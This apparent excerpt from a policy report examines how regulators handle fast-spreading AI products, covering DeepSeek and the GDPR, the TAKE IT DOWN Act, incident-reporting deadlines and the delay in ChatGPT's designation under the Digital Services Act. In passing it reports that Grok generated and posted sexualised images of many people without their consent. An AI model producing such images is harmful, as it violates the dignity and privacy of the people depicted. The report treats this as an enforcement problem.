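Apple and Google would have had to judge a difficult legal question. Berlin argued that DeepSeek transferred data to China without the safeguards that the GDPR requires. But *DeepSeek One Year Later* points out that under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from European users is not making a "transfer". The company could still be breaking the GDPR in other ways, such as by failing to protect the data properly, as the Garante had argued. Berlin therefore relied on one of the more debatable arguments in a procedure that works best when the illegality is obvious.

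Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises the broader objection that app stores could end up judging complicated privacy disputes. A non-binding notice could also make an app illegal in one EU country while it remains legal in another. These are serious problems, though the alternative in this case was to leave the app alone. A binding order to the stores, with a right of appeal, would return the decision to a public authority.

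Ofcom has a more powerful option, which is to make internet providers block a service, but it needs a court order to do so. In the suicide forum case, it used a softer method. In July 2026, it told internet providers that its rules on treating all traffic equally do not stop them from including suicide material in their content filters. Major search engines had also removed links to the forum after the investigation. These steps need no court order, but they depend on the companies' cooperation, and customers can usually switch filters off.

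### Deadlines that start automatically

An automatic deadline saves an authority the time it would need to decide whether to act. For example, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, if that person did not consent to its publication. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The rule covers AI-generated images, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

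Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so the requirement did not yet apply when Grok's images spread in January. It would have helped with the images that stayed online after X restricted the tool.

The 48 hours start only when someone sends a request, so a victim has to discover the image first. Grok posted so many images that many victims would never have known. The rule applies to images a platform publishes and does not stop a chatbot from making more. Like the EU's ban on nudification systems, it leaves out edits that put a woman in an ordinary bikini. Critics worry that platforms will remove lawful images because they have only two days to check a request and face no penalty for removing too much in good faith.

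Other automatic deadlines require companies to report incidents to the authorities:

| Law | What the company must report | Deadline after it learns of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
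| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Only the GDPR's deadline applied in any of the cases so far. A company can report within that deadline without informing the right authority, as OpenAI did when it reported the ChatGPT bug to the Irish authority.

The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems will have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply. According to Liu, the rules for AI built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" as within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

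SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, but it defines incidents narrowly. They cover dangers such as model theft or loss of control that causes injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sexualised images of thousands of people would probably not count. These laws can give the authorities early warning of a cyberattack or an accident, but not of a popular product that harms people one at a time. Under all of them, the company decides first whether something counts as an incident.

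### ChatGPT and the threshold of 45 million users

A size threshold is meant to bring a product under stricter rules when enough people use it. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform or search engine becomes "very large" at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services must publish their user numbers every six months. The Commission then decides whether to designate the service, and the extra duties begin four months after it notifies the company of the designation.

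OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search feature, which looks things up on the web, and not for the chatbot as a whole.

| Period or date of the figure | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Published in April 2026 | about 159 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

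The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two figures. The second, 41.3 million, was just below the threshold of 45 million, but it is a six-month average for a feature that was growing fast, so use in the last months of the period was almost certainly higher. For example, if monthly users had risen in a straight line from 20 million in October 2024 to about 63 million in March 2025, the average would have been 41.3 million and the feature would have passed 45 million in January.

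On 22 October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had 120.4 million monthly users, well over twice the legal threshold for designation (Agence Europe, *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). The Commission still had to decide whether a chatbot that writes an answer, instead of returning a list of links, is an "online search engine". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it is, because the law should look at what the service does for its users. The Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026 (Agence Europe, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*), but it was still assessing the question when OpenAI published its next figure in late April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

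The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, 313 days after OpenAI published the first figure above the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks to children, health and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under these rules. In early December 2026, just over four years after its launch, ChatGPT is still in the four-month preparation period.

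The count has kept rising. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million users for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some ChatGPT users use its search feature, and that a conversation does not necessarily involve a web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. A similar argument applied to Grok, but X's reports left it out, so the Commission may have to settle the same question twice.

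This history shows that a threshold of this kind is poorly suited to a sudden surge, partly because it uses a six-month average. A product that went from no EU users to 100 million in the last month of the period would report an average of about 17 million. DeepSeek's surge peaked within weeks and could have passed without coming near the threshold. Publication, designation and the preparation period then add more time.

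The available emergency powers also depend on designation. The Commission can use Article 70 only against services designated as very large, so it could not have ordered interim measures against ChatGPT under this law before 31 August 2026, however many people were using it. National authorities can take interim measures against the smaller services they supervise, but for a company based in Dublin, that power belongs mainly to Ireland.

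Some of this delay should not recur, because the next chatbot with a search feature will probably not raise the same legal question for the Commission. A shorter measuring period, such as the latest month, would also reduce delay. But it would cover products whose popularity was about to collapse, and their makers would have to prepare risk assessments after the users had left.

The AI Act uses a threshold that companies can reach before anyone uses the product. A general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. This gives officials an earlier warning than a user count, but it doesn't measure how many people use the model. DeepSeek said it had trained its model for only $5.6 million, so a threshold based on computing power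 might well have missed it. A new photo-editing button may also attract users without needing a large new model.

### Due process, missing offices and the European task force

Regulators have to follow legal steps that protect companies and users from bad decisions. In evidence quoted in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), Ofcom listed these steps as consulting the public, gathering robust evidence, taking account of human rights and letting companies respond. Smith, who writes about internet law, considers such constraints inevitable in a system that gives a regulator broad and flexible powers. Supporters of the Act complain that Ofcom is too slow, while critics say the Act makes platforms remove too much. Weakening the safeguards might satisfy the supporters but lead platforms to remove even more.

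The safeguards can also come after a temporary order. The Garante restricted ChatGPT first, and OpenAI made its case afterwards. TikTok had only two days to respond to a proposed suspension. A full investigation takes much longer because it may end in a large fine that the company will challenge in court.

A company without a local office creates a different kind of delay, because the regulator may have nobody to send an order to and nothing to seize if the company ignores it. The suicide forum had not paid its £950,000 fine by the 12 June deadline. Its provider is in the United States, so Ofcom may have to rely on an American court recognising a British judgment. Griffiths writes that collecting fines from foreign sites with no British assets can be particularly hard. Fines therefore deter such companies less, and the power to cut off their access to users matters more.

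A company without an office in the EU faces many regulators there instead of one. By 11 February 2025, authorities in about ten countries had questioned DeepSeek, begun examining it or warned the public about it. The next day, the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, widened its ChatGPT task force to cover enforcement against AI companies in general. It also announced plans for a quick-response team for urgent cases.

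The task force can spare authorities from repeating one another's work by letting them share findings. That could have helped with DeepSeek. Italy recorded in January that DeepSeek had no EU representative, and Greece was still pursuing the issue in May. But the task force cannot issue orders, and its record so far does not suggest that it works quickly. The Board set up the original version in April 2023, two weeks after Italy's order against ChatGPT, and it published its preliminary views in May 2024.

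The quick-response team is meant to help regulators act faster, though the announcement set no deadline for it to act. It would be most useful against a company with no EU office, because every national authority could then issue its own order on the same day, based on the same evidence. If the company has an office in Dublin, the team can only advise. Either the Irish regulator must act, or another authority must use the three-month urgency procedure and persuade the Board to extend it.
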